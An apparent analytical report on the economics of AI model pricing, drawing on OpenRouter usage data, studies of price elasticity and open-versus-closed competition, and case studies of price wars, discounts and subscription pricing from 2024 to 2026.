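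It is unclear whether the average cost of a task has fallen at constant quality. Zhu tried to measure this, but had only one count of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. The results ranged from a substantial fall to a substantial rise. These results don't contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, because Zhu's task prices covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest way to reach some score.

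Part of the gap between Epoch AI's figure and the hedonic indexes probably comes from this difference between tokens and tasks. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a certain capability. That price fell 37 percent a year among models better than the January 2025 median, and 57 percent among those above the top-quarter mark. Both declines are well below 92 percent, so choosing the cheapest model explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI also allowed for models that reach the same score with fewer tokens or a lower reasoning setting.

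### The gap between open and closed models

At any one time, open models are about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores, according to a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap, 87 percent, for late 2025. Some of the gap is evidence of pricing power, but some may reflect the cost of providing better reliability, security or support.

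The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks falling prices make open models less of a threat than they seem. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that frontier models are improving and also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Luna's list price, for example, is less than a tenth of Kimi K3's. Price lists don't show whether Luna is good enough for the same work, but closed developers can clearly sell cheap models when they want to.

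Tabarrok's argument is better evidence that developers can keep customers than that they can keep charging them a premium. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, open models offered most of the best deals on GPQA Diamond at low and moderate costs, while closed models achieved most of the lowest error rates. A closed developer that matches open models' prices for simpler work has to profit from that work through volume or lower serving costs.

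A constant percentage gap between closed and open models' prices also gives the closed developer a smaller premium per token as prices fall. Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million tokens and an equally capable open one costs $1. If both prices fall to a tenth, the open model is still 90 percent cheaper, but the closed developer's premium has shrunk from $9 to 90 cents per million tokens. To collect the same total premium, the developer must sell ten times as many tokens or introduce a better model that commands a higher price.

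### List prices and margins

Large customers often negotiate discounts, which developers rarely disclose. Actual prices have fallen faster than these indexes suggest if discounts have grown, and more slowly if they have shrunk. Zhang and colleagues' OpenRouter data avoid this problem because customers there pay list prices, but the data exclude large businesses with their own contracts.

Caching lowers the bill further. With a typical discount, cached input tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price. If 9,000 of the 10,000 input tokens in the earlier request to Sol are already cached, the input costs just under 1 cent instead of 5, and the whole request costs about 4 cents instead of 8, even though the list price hasn't changed.

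The indexes exclude subscriptions. If a subscriber paying $20 a month uses twice as many tokens, the price per token halves even though the posted fee stays the same. A stricter usage limit can likewise raise the price per token without changing the fee.

The biggest gap in posted-price data is the cost of serving customers. List prices may be far above that cost, or below it if investors are subsidising customers, and a fall in price does not show whether the margin is growing or shrinking. In the example below, a developer halves its price from $10 to $5 per million tokens.

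| Serving cost per million tokens | Gross margin | Left towards training per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $4 before the price cut | 60% | $6 |
| $3 after the cut | 40% | $2 |
| $2 after the cut | 60% | $3 |
| $1 after the cut | 80% | $4 |

In the last case, the developer's price halves but its margin rises to 80 percent, because its costs fall by three-quarters. A cost reduction that large is plausible, since Nishball and colleagues found that moving from Nvidia's H100 chips to the GB300 cut the cost of a token by about 90 percent. But the developer keeps $4 from each million tokens instead of $6, so it must sell 50 percent more of them to cover the same training bill.

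## Usage data: how quickly customers leave a model

Usage data show how long customers keep paying for a model. Most of the public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that publishes how many tokens each model processes there. Developers rarely disclose such figures for their own sales.

### What OpenRouter covers

OpenRouter sells access to more than 400 models at the sellers' posted prices and adds a small fee. It handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens.

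OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, and about half of the tokens they use are for programming. The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and everyone who uses an AI developer's own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenRouter's data therefore cover the customers most likely to leave. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to move more slowly than these customers, but they don't expect the same of people who use consumer apps. The developer of a consumer app usually moves everyone to its new model on release day, so the old model loses its users at least as fast as on OpenRouter, but the developer keeps them as customers.

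Agents also distort the token counts, because an agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In October 2026 the average agent request contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's request, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). By November agents accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but only 54 percent of spending.

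### How fast a version loses its share

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from 437 archived copies of its pages and added data from its API for the latest weeks. They treated each model version as a separate product, where a version is one fixed set of weights with its own name, price and release date. The panel covers 41 developers and is also the basis for their price index. They calculated each version's weekly revenue from its tokens and list prices, then divided it by all paid revenue that week to get its revenue share.

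The measurements start four weeks after a version's launch, to give customers time to try it. The main results cover 62 frontier versions, which ranked in the top tenth for capability when they launched. The median version lost half its revenue share in 12 weeks, three-quarters in 20 weeks and 96 percent in a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, rose to 18 percent of paid revenue but had less than 1 percent a year after its launch.

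Customers leave a model version long before its developer withdraws it. Developers typically announce a version's retirement 11 months after its release, when its share has fallen to 2.5 percent of its peak.

To find out who gained the lost share, Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed. They assumed that these versions' own appeal was no longer changing, so any further fall in their share had to come from competing models. On this basis, newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers swap one of its versions for another. Price cuts on older versions accounted for almost none of the loss.

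The speed of the decline is better established than the four-fifths share of it attributed to rivals, which comes from only 28 versions that were still on sale after a year. That share falls to 53 percent if the comparison group contains only versions at least a year old, and to about two-thirds if the frontier is defined as the top tenth of each week's new releases.

A developer can therefore hold its price steady and still face intense competition. Over the life of each of the four leading versions that the economists examined, rivals released between 48 and 74 comparable or better models, more than one every two weeks.

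But a customer who leaves a version may stay with its developer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release put a developer ahead of its rivals, the extra revenue showed no measurable decline within a year, because the developer's later versions retained it. Their model implies that a leading developer that stopped releasing new versions while its rivals kept improving would lose share at a rate of about 87 percent a year.

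Developers' positions can also change within months. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic had half of OpenRouter's tokens at its peak in early 2025. Google overtook it and had just over 40 percent by midyear. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model.

### The customers who stay longest

OpenRouter sorts a sample of requests by subject, so Zhang and colleagues could measure the decline separately for each use. The table shows some of their results, based on shares of tokens rather than shares of revenue.

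| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a frontier version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no measurable decline |

Programmers gain more from a better model than people using one for translation, because a coding agent often fails when its model makes a mistake, while an older model is often good enough for translation. Companies that make coding agents also buy so many tokens that they quickly recover the cost of testing a replacement. New customers keep adopting a translation model for most of its first year, which may hide the start of its decline in usage.

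Customers who stay don't necessarily pay well. Demirer and colleagues found that translation customers paid an average of 17 cents per million prompt tokens in late 2025, while those using models for search-engine optimisation paid $1.40. Demirer and colleagues also count programming among the uses for which customers will pay extra for a better model. A developer's most loyal customers may therefore be satisfied with a cheap model, while many of those who pay for the best model leave as soon as a better one appears.

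### Losing share while keeping revenue

The 96 percent is a loss of market share, and a version's revenue can stay level if the market grows fast enough. Suppose a version earns $10 million a year in a $100 million market, and a year later its share has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent. It still earns $10 million if the market has grown tenfold, but only $3 million if the market has tripled.

OpenRouter's growth offset most of the decline. Its paid revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Zhang and colleagues found that the median version, among the 28 still on sale at the end of that year, had lost 91 percent of its token share but only 8 percent of its revenue. Under the other definition of the frontier, the top tenth of each week's new releases, revenue fell 39 percent.

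The largest developers' total revenue grew more slowly than OpenRouter's. If the market had grown at the developers' pace, the median version's revenue would have fallen 67 to 78 percent. Growth gives a developer more time to recover what it spent on a version, but once growth slows, the same loss of share reduces its revenue much more.

### New demand or rivals' customers?

Studies of individual releases suggest milder competition. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, but use of OpenAI's, DeepSeek's and Meta's models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon overtook the models it seemed most likely to compete with, yet none of them lost much use. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without visibly reducing use of other models,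 although at first Google offered only a free version with strict limits.

Fradkin concluded that developers could keep some pricing power because customers have different preferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60 percent on a coding test. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 percent, but customers used Claude more. They may have valued qualities that the test did not measure, or their software may have worked better with Claude.

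These results conflict less with those of Zhang and colleagues than they seem to, because Fradkin measured the number of tokens instead of market share. Suppose model A processes 50 billion of a market's 100 billion tokens a day, and a new model B attracts 100 billion tokens a day of new demand. A has lost no customers, but its share has halved to 25 percent. By Fradkin's measure, B has expanded the market, while by Zhang and colleagues' measure, it has taken half of A's share. The four-fifths taken by rivals therefore includes new business that the older version failed to win as well as customers it lost.

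The studies also cover different lengths of time. Demirer and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis with more releases, looking at the 20 days before and after each one. Zhang and colleagues estimate that only a third of the effect on older models appears within three weeks, so 20-day charts would miss most of it.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked model use in 277 applications. Older model versions lost share inside these applications almost as fast as on OpenRouter as a whole, so the decline did not come mainly from older applications losing users. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter.

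The studies disagree about whose customers a new model attracts. In their main calculation, Zhang and colleagues assume that a new model draws customers from every other model in proportion to that model's share. But Demirer and colleagues found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, its gain nearly matched its predecessor's loss. If such cases are common, developers keep more of their customers than the rapid decline of individual versions suggests.

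### One model or several?

Customers that already use several models, a practice economists call multihoming, can leave one of them more easily. Demirer and colleagues found in records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But for most of these firms, a single model accounted for more than 90 percent of use, which suggests that they were mainly experimenting with the others.

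OpenRouter customers appear to spread their use more widely. Using data on individual accounts, Borri and colleagues found that the average account used more than five models and that 70 percent of accounts used at least two providers. Fradkin found that two popular coding applications, Cline and Roo Code, used Claude most but also used Gemini and other models heavily.

The measures differ too much for a direct comparison. Borri and colleagues counted every model an account used, however little, and an application's total combines the choices of many people. The Azure records omit models that a firm bought elsewhere. OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that also bought Claude from Amazon could appear to use only OpenAI's models. Even a firm that relies on one model may replace it six months later.

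Some customers stay with a model for months. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, grouped customers by the month in which they first used a model. About 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a much higher proportion than in later groups. The study attributes this to customers building their systems around the first model that solves a difficult problem for them. However, it counted customers as active if they came back at all, even if they had moved most of their work elsewhere.

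MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes the persistence of older models as surprising, given how easily OpenRouter customers can switch. The paper suggests that testing a replacement may cost more than it seems.

### How strongly customers respond to price

Three studies of OpenRouter produced very different estimates of price elasticity, which here means the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent.

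| Study | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, without adjusting for quality | about 0.06 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different versions, adjusting for capability and other features | about 0.7 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts selling the same open model | 1.11 |

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use against the average price customers paid for it. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, which they took to suggest that demand is insensitive to price. But better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers. A strong model at $10 and a weak one at $1 could each sell 100 trillion tokens, which would make price appear to make no difference, even though the strong model might lose most of its customers if its price doubled.

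Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing versions while adjusting for capability, speed and other features. Their estimate is probably still too low, because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't measure, such as reliability. They looked for a natural experiment in DeepSeek's release of very cheap models in early 2025, but competitors barely changed their list prices. They also studied cases where closed developers changed the price of an existing version. After allowing for customers' slow reactions, they estimated a response of 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49.

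Demirer and colleagues used price differences between hosts of the same open model, which largely controls for model quality. But their estimate measures switching between hosts, which does not require customers to change models. OpenRouter also automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts, so part of the response to price is not a customer's decision. Even so, a host that cuts its price by 10 percent gains only about 12 percent more tokens, a small increase given that its competitors sell the same model. Differences in speed and limited spare capacity may partly explain the weak response.

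If a developer has chosen its most profitable price, the elasticity of its customers' full response to a price change can't be below 1. Suppose the hypothetical developer, which charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 to serve them, sells 100 trillion tokens and then raises its price to $11.

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Revenue | Serving cost | Profit before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
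| Before the price rise | 100 trillion | $1,000 million | $400 million | $600 million |
| 0.06 | 99.4 trillion | $1,094 million | $398 million | $696 million |
| 0.7 | 93.5 trillion | $1,029 million | $374 million | $655 million |
| 1.11 | 90.0 trillion | $990 million | $360 million | $630 million |
| 1.67 | 85.3 trillion | $938 million | $341 million | $597 million |

With an elasticity of 0.7, raising the price brings the developer more revenue and leaves it fewer tokens to serve, so it should keep raising the price until customers become more sensitive. The original $10 is the most profitable price only if the elasticity is about 1.67. Zhang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a typical reported gross margin of 73 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4. The calculation relies on the assumption that developers already charge the most profitable price, so the result isn't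 independent evidence of how customers behave.

Slow reactions help explain the low estimates. At the speed of adjustment Zhang and colleagues found, less than half of the eventual response appears within four weeks of a price change. Developers may also charge less than the price that would maximize current profit to win customers for later, in which case the true elasticity could be below 1.

These estimates don't measure how total demand responds when every model gets cheaper. 凤凰网科技 reported that the average price paid on OpenRouter fell 84 percent between early January and late November 2026, from 88 to 14 cents per million tokens, while the number of paid tokens rose 52-fold. Those figures alone would imply an elasticity above 2, but the use of agents took off in the same months and probably accounts for much of the growth. Demirer and colleagues expect the short-run elasticity of total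 demand to be well below their figure of 1.11, because a customer can change hosts more easily than it can find new uses for AI. They think the response could be larger over several years.

### Open and closed models' shares

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025 even though they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Taboga, citing the same research, gives prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and 23 cents for open ones, a ratio of about eight.

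Closed models' share of revenue was even higher, at over 95 percent, because their tokens cost six times as much. Out of every 100 tokens, the 80 closed ones bring in as much as 480 open ones would, so the 20 open ones account for only 4 percent of revenue.

Nagle and Yue found that open models typically matched the best closed ones on tests within three to six months. Many customers still used a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher. Moving that work to open models would have cut the average price by more than 70 percent. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in familiar brands or wariness of foreign models held customers back, but they can't tell from their data how much each reason mattered.

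Other studies of 2025 found a larger share for open models. Demirer and colleagues found that the share rose from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then returned to 25 percent by December as customers adopted xAI's closed models. Aubakirova and colleagues put the share at about a third late in the year. The studies cover different months and may treat free requests differently, but in all of them closed models handled most tokens.

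That changed in 2026. Taboga tracked the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Four US developers' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four developers' share fell sharply in the first half of 2026, even though use of their closed models almost tripled in those six months, because use of all other models grew about sixteenfold. Over the whole period, use of the four developers' closed models grew nearly fortyfold. The other models include closed models from other companies and the four developers' own open models, so their 77 percent share is not a measure of open models' share.

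Open models' lead in tokens probably persisted into the autumn. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone handled 65 trillion. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed that version at 78 trillion tokens a week, after a 28 percent drop.

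Writing software to a given design was the largest category of spending on OpenRouter in November, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of that spending, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent.

The four US developers may therefore have kept most of the revenue even with only 23 percent of the tokens. If their closed models still cost six times as much per token as all other models in July 2026, the developers would have received about 64 percent of spending, or about 47 percent at three times the price.

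凤凰网科技 reported that the shift to cheaper open models accounted for 28 percent of the fall in OpenRouter's average price in 2026, and greater use of cached tokens for another 33 percent. But total spending on the platform rose 8.4-fold between January and November, so a developer's revenue there grew unless its share of spending fell by more than 88 percent.

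## Cases of discounting, price wars and price rises

A price cut can mean that a developer's costs have fallen, that a rival has forced it to accept a lower margin, or that it is giving up profit now to win customers it hopes to charge more later. Other evidence should differ between these cases, even when the new price is the same.

| Explanation | What the developer is doing | What one would expect to see |
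|---|---|---|
| Cost reduction | Passing on savings while keeping its margin | Serving costs fall about as far as the price |
| Competition | Accepting a lower margin to keep customers | The price falls further than costs, especially on models with close rivals |
| Promotion | Charging less for a while to attract customers | The discount has an end date, and the price then rises |
| Predatory pricing | Selling below cost to drive rivals out | Rivals leave, the price rises and nobody returns to undercut it |
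| Price discrimination | Taking a higher margin from some customers than from others | Prices differ by more than the cost of serving each group |

Predatory pricing is hard to make profitable in this industry. A developer that drove out its rivals and then raised its price would still compete with independent hosts, which can keep selling access to any open model they have downloaded.

Individual cases can show that developers discount, fight price wars and raise prices, but not how often. The press reports an 80 percent price cut but not the far more common months in which a closed model's price stays the same.

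### The Chinese price war of May 2024

In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at 14 cents per million input tokens. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 at $30 the year before, and its new GPT-4o cost $5. Alibaba and Baidu soon cut their own prices, and in July OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-4o mini, at 15 cents.

Du tested 60 list prices for a change in trend and found the clearest one at the start of May 2024. Du concludes that technology drove prices down before then and competition did afterwards. However, the test does not show what caused the change. DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4o both came out that month, and only 16 of the 60 prices are from before the break. Du also credits more efficient model designs with much of that year's progress, so falling costs and competition probably both lowered prices. Du estimates that DeepSeek's market share rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months.

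The cheapest Chinese models cost about as much per token now as they did then. DeepSeek launched V4 Flash in April 2026 at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Customers now get a far better model for the same input price. But Chinese developers also sell expensive models now. In July 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 listed at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cost more than twice as much.

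### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came out on 20 January 2025 at 55 cents per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's o1-preview, the nearest equivalent, cost $15 and $60, or 27 times as much. Even GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering, cost more than four times as much as R1.

Competitors barely changed their list prices in response. In the second quarter of 2025, reasoning models in Du's sample cost $10 per million input tokens, 18 times R1's price. American developers released new products instead, and some published open-weight models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS in August 2025. They could keep their prices because their customers stayed. In the year after R1's release, use of the four leading US developers' closed models on OpenRouter grew more than thirteenfold, and their share of tokens barely changed.

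R1's design explains at least part of its low price. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which takes about an eighteenth of the computation of using them all. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, but those don't affect the cost of serving a token, and Taboga notes that later analyses raised doubts about the reported figures.

DeepSeek may have accepted a thin margin to attract attention, but predatory pricing is an unlikely explanation for R1's low price. Other hosts could sell R1 too, so DeepSeek could not later have raised its price much without losing customers to them.

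### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It came third on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Taboga compares the cost of running the whole set on K3 and on its competitors.

| Model | Input per million tokens | Output per million tokens | Cost of running all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
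| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Moonshot was charging for K3's quality and not trying to be the cheapest seller. K3 was somewhat cheaper than the best closed models but well over three times as expensive as GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5, which scored slightly lower. It was also the slowest of the six, generating text at about half the speed of Sol.

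Demand still exceeded what Moonshot could serve, and within days it paused new subscriptions rather than raise its price. Its competitors had less reason to match its prices while it lacked the capacity to take many of their customers, although that limit protects them less once other hosts can run the same weights.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after K3, at the same price as Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 overtook K3 on the index. Google also released new models, including the fast Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold back finished models so they can respond to a rival's release, but Taboga found no public evidence of this. K3 shows that an open-weight developer can, at least for a while, charge far more than the cheapest sellers if its model is good enough.

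### The price war of 2026

The price war followed price rises at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at double its previous API prices, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the same list price as Opus 4.6 but cost 30 to 40 percent more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

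By June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling costs "a huge issue" for businesses. OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic to cut prices too, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026). The table shows the main changes that followed, taken mostly from Woolf's timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Old price (input / output) | New price (input / output) |
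|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, replacing GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | $5 / $30 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
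| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

OpenAI's price rise lasted about five months. GPT-6 Sol costs less per token than OpenAI charged before the doubling, although OpenAI now sells a larger model, Astra, at a higher price. GPT-6 Sol performed poorly, and OpenAI replaced it a week later with GPT-6.1 Sol. The replacement nearly matched Astra at a fifth of the price, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

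The July cuts are the best test of whether lower costs explain the lower prices, because OpenAI published figures for some of its savings. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level code that runs on the chips, which reduced the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. Sol's experiments also improved the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent. Together, the two savings would lower the cost of a token by about 30 percent, which is enough to explain Terra's 20 percent price cut but not Luna's 80 percent cut.

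Customers now pay 20 cents for Luna usage that used to cost them a dollar. Assuming the savings applied equally to Luna, OpenAI covers its serving cost at the new price only if that cost was below about 29 cents before the savings, a gross margin of at least 71 percent. If Luna's margin was instead 43 percent, OpenAI's overall figure for 2025, OpenAI would now spend 40 cents to serve what it sells for 20 cents. Either Luna was very profitable before, or OpenAI made larger savings than it published, or it now sells Luna at a loss.

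Competition fits the pattern of cuts better than costs do. Woolf points out, using OpenAI's own chart, that Luna at its old price would have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. OpenAI cut Luna's price the most and at first left the price of Sol, its best model, unchanged. It halved Luna's price again in September and has shown no sign of planning to raise it later, as a predatory seller would.

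On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. That was too little time for either to develop a model in response to the other's announcement, so each had probably planned for the other to cut prices. Both said they were passing on efficiency gains. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, said the two were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit from AI (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). Both accounts can be true, because better engineering lowers costs and competition determines how much of the saving customers get.

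Some cuts don't appear in the headline prices. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs the same for input and output as Fable 5, but the price of cached input fell from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Woolf estimates that this made coding with the model 70 to 75 percent cheaper, assuming that cached tokens account for nearly all of the bill. The saving is smaller if the coding agent also reads and writes a fair amount of new text. The price of a step with 97,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens falls 44 percent, from 16.7 cents to 9.4 cents.

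Customers responded by buying much more. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests to many developers' models. The average cost per token there fell to 43 percent of its April level by October, yet total spending rose, so customers must have bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Better models and the spread of agents also raised demand, so the price cuts don't account for all of the increase. In early October, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic.

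GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, costs $2 and $10, the same as its September predecessors, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Sol*. TrustList says this is a quarter of the new Astra's price. Sol used to cost a fifth as much as Astra, so the larger model's price has probably fallen by about 20 percent.

### Launch promotions and speed tiers

Competition led Anthropic and OpenAI to turn temporary discounts into lasting price cuts. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 at a temporary price of $2 for input and $10 for output. It had planned to raise the price later but made it permanent on 10 August. OpenAI's discount on GPT-5.6 Sol was due to last at least until 21 November, but by September OpenAI was selling the next Sol model at half the discounted price.

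Promotions sometimes end in a price rise, as they did for the two popular models that pushed up Zhang and colleagues' matched-model index. OpenAI has scheduled another rise for the "ultrafast" version of GPT-6.2 Sol, which sells at three times the standard price until 28 February 2027 and at six times the standard price after that. If OpenAI goes through with the increase and keeps its customers, that will be better evidence of pricing power than a high launch price, because customers will have had time to compare alternatives.

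The same model also sells at several other speeds, according to TrustList.

| GPT-6.2 Sol service | Price compared with standard | Input per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | 50% less | $1.00 |
| Results within eight hours | 40% less | $1.20 |
| Results within two hours | 30% less | $1.40 |
| Standard | | $2.00 |
| Fast | 2 times | $4.00 |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | 3 times | $6.00 |
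| Ultrafast, afterwards | 6 times | $12.00 |

A bank whose customers are waiting for an answer will pay more for speed than a researcher who can leave a job running overnight. Charging them different prices lets OpenAI earn more from the bank without losing the researcher. Part of the price difference reflects cost. A chip generates text faster for each customer when it serves fewer at once, so faster service costs more per customer, while patient customers can use chips that would otherwise be idle. OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of each service, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sixfold price difference is extra margin.

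### Subscriptions and free offers

Work that cost $200 a month on a flat-rate subscription could cost several thousand dollars if the same tokens were bought through an API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic*. Most providers have since moved their business customers to usage-based billing.

A developer can charge less for a subscription than the list price of the tokens used and still not lose money. Suppose a plan costs $200 a month and serving tokens costs the developer 40 percent of their list price. A heavy subscriber who uses $3,000 worth of tokens costs the developer $1,200, a loss of $1,000. A light subscriber who uses $100 worth costs $40, which leaves $160. The developer breaks even with a little over six light subscribers for every heavy one. Agents make losses more likely because they let one person use as many tokens as dozens of people typing questions.

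Developers have responded by limiting what subscribers can use. In June 2026 the research firm Forrester wrote in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that AI use was still partly subsidised and that new limits had frustrated many of Anthropic's customers. It predicted that scrutiny from public investors would end these subsidies, but gave no figures for their size. Anthropic also left Fable 5 out of most subscription plans, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

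The limits can loosen again when costs fall. Anthropic raised them when it launched the more efficient Opus 5.5. In July OpenAI left its subscription fees and allowances unchanged but made Luna and Terra use them up more slowly. Its August discount on Sol applied to the API and to extra credits but not to the usage included in Plus, Pro and Business plans, according to *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Customers who pay by the token can compare suppliers' prices more easily than subscribers can, so OpenAI had more reason to give them the discount.

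Consumer plans are also getting cheaper. In June 2026 Google cut the monthly price of AI Plus, its cheapest paid plan, from $7.99 to $4.99, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Meta, by contrast, was introducing its first paid AI plans, starting at $7.99. Some free offers require customers to share data. A user on OpenAI's forum described an allowance of 10 million free Terra tokens a day, worth $20 at Terra's input price, for customers who let OpenAI train on their data.

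Meta comes closest to being accused of predatory pricing. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that Meta prices its Muse Spark model near or below cost to turn AI models into a commodity, which it can afford because of its advertising income. If so, Meta, unlike an ordinary predatory seller, doesn't need to raise the price later, because it could gain just from keeping OpenAI and Anthropic from earning high margins. Meta's serving costs are not public, so the claim remains PitchBook's opinion, but it describes a real danger for standalone developers, who can't wait for such a competitor to run out of money.

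### A customer that moved everything

The startup Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to a news report cited by Taboga. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

PitchBook argues that such savings are often illusory. It estimated that, including staff time spent on failures, a typical business task cost $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the cheapest model. The comparison depends heavily on how much staff time each failure takes. A company whose employees must check every answer may save money by paying for the better model, but one whose software can detect errors and retry automatically loses much less when a cheap model fails.

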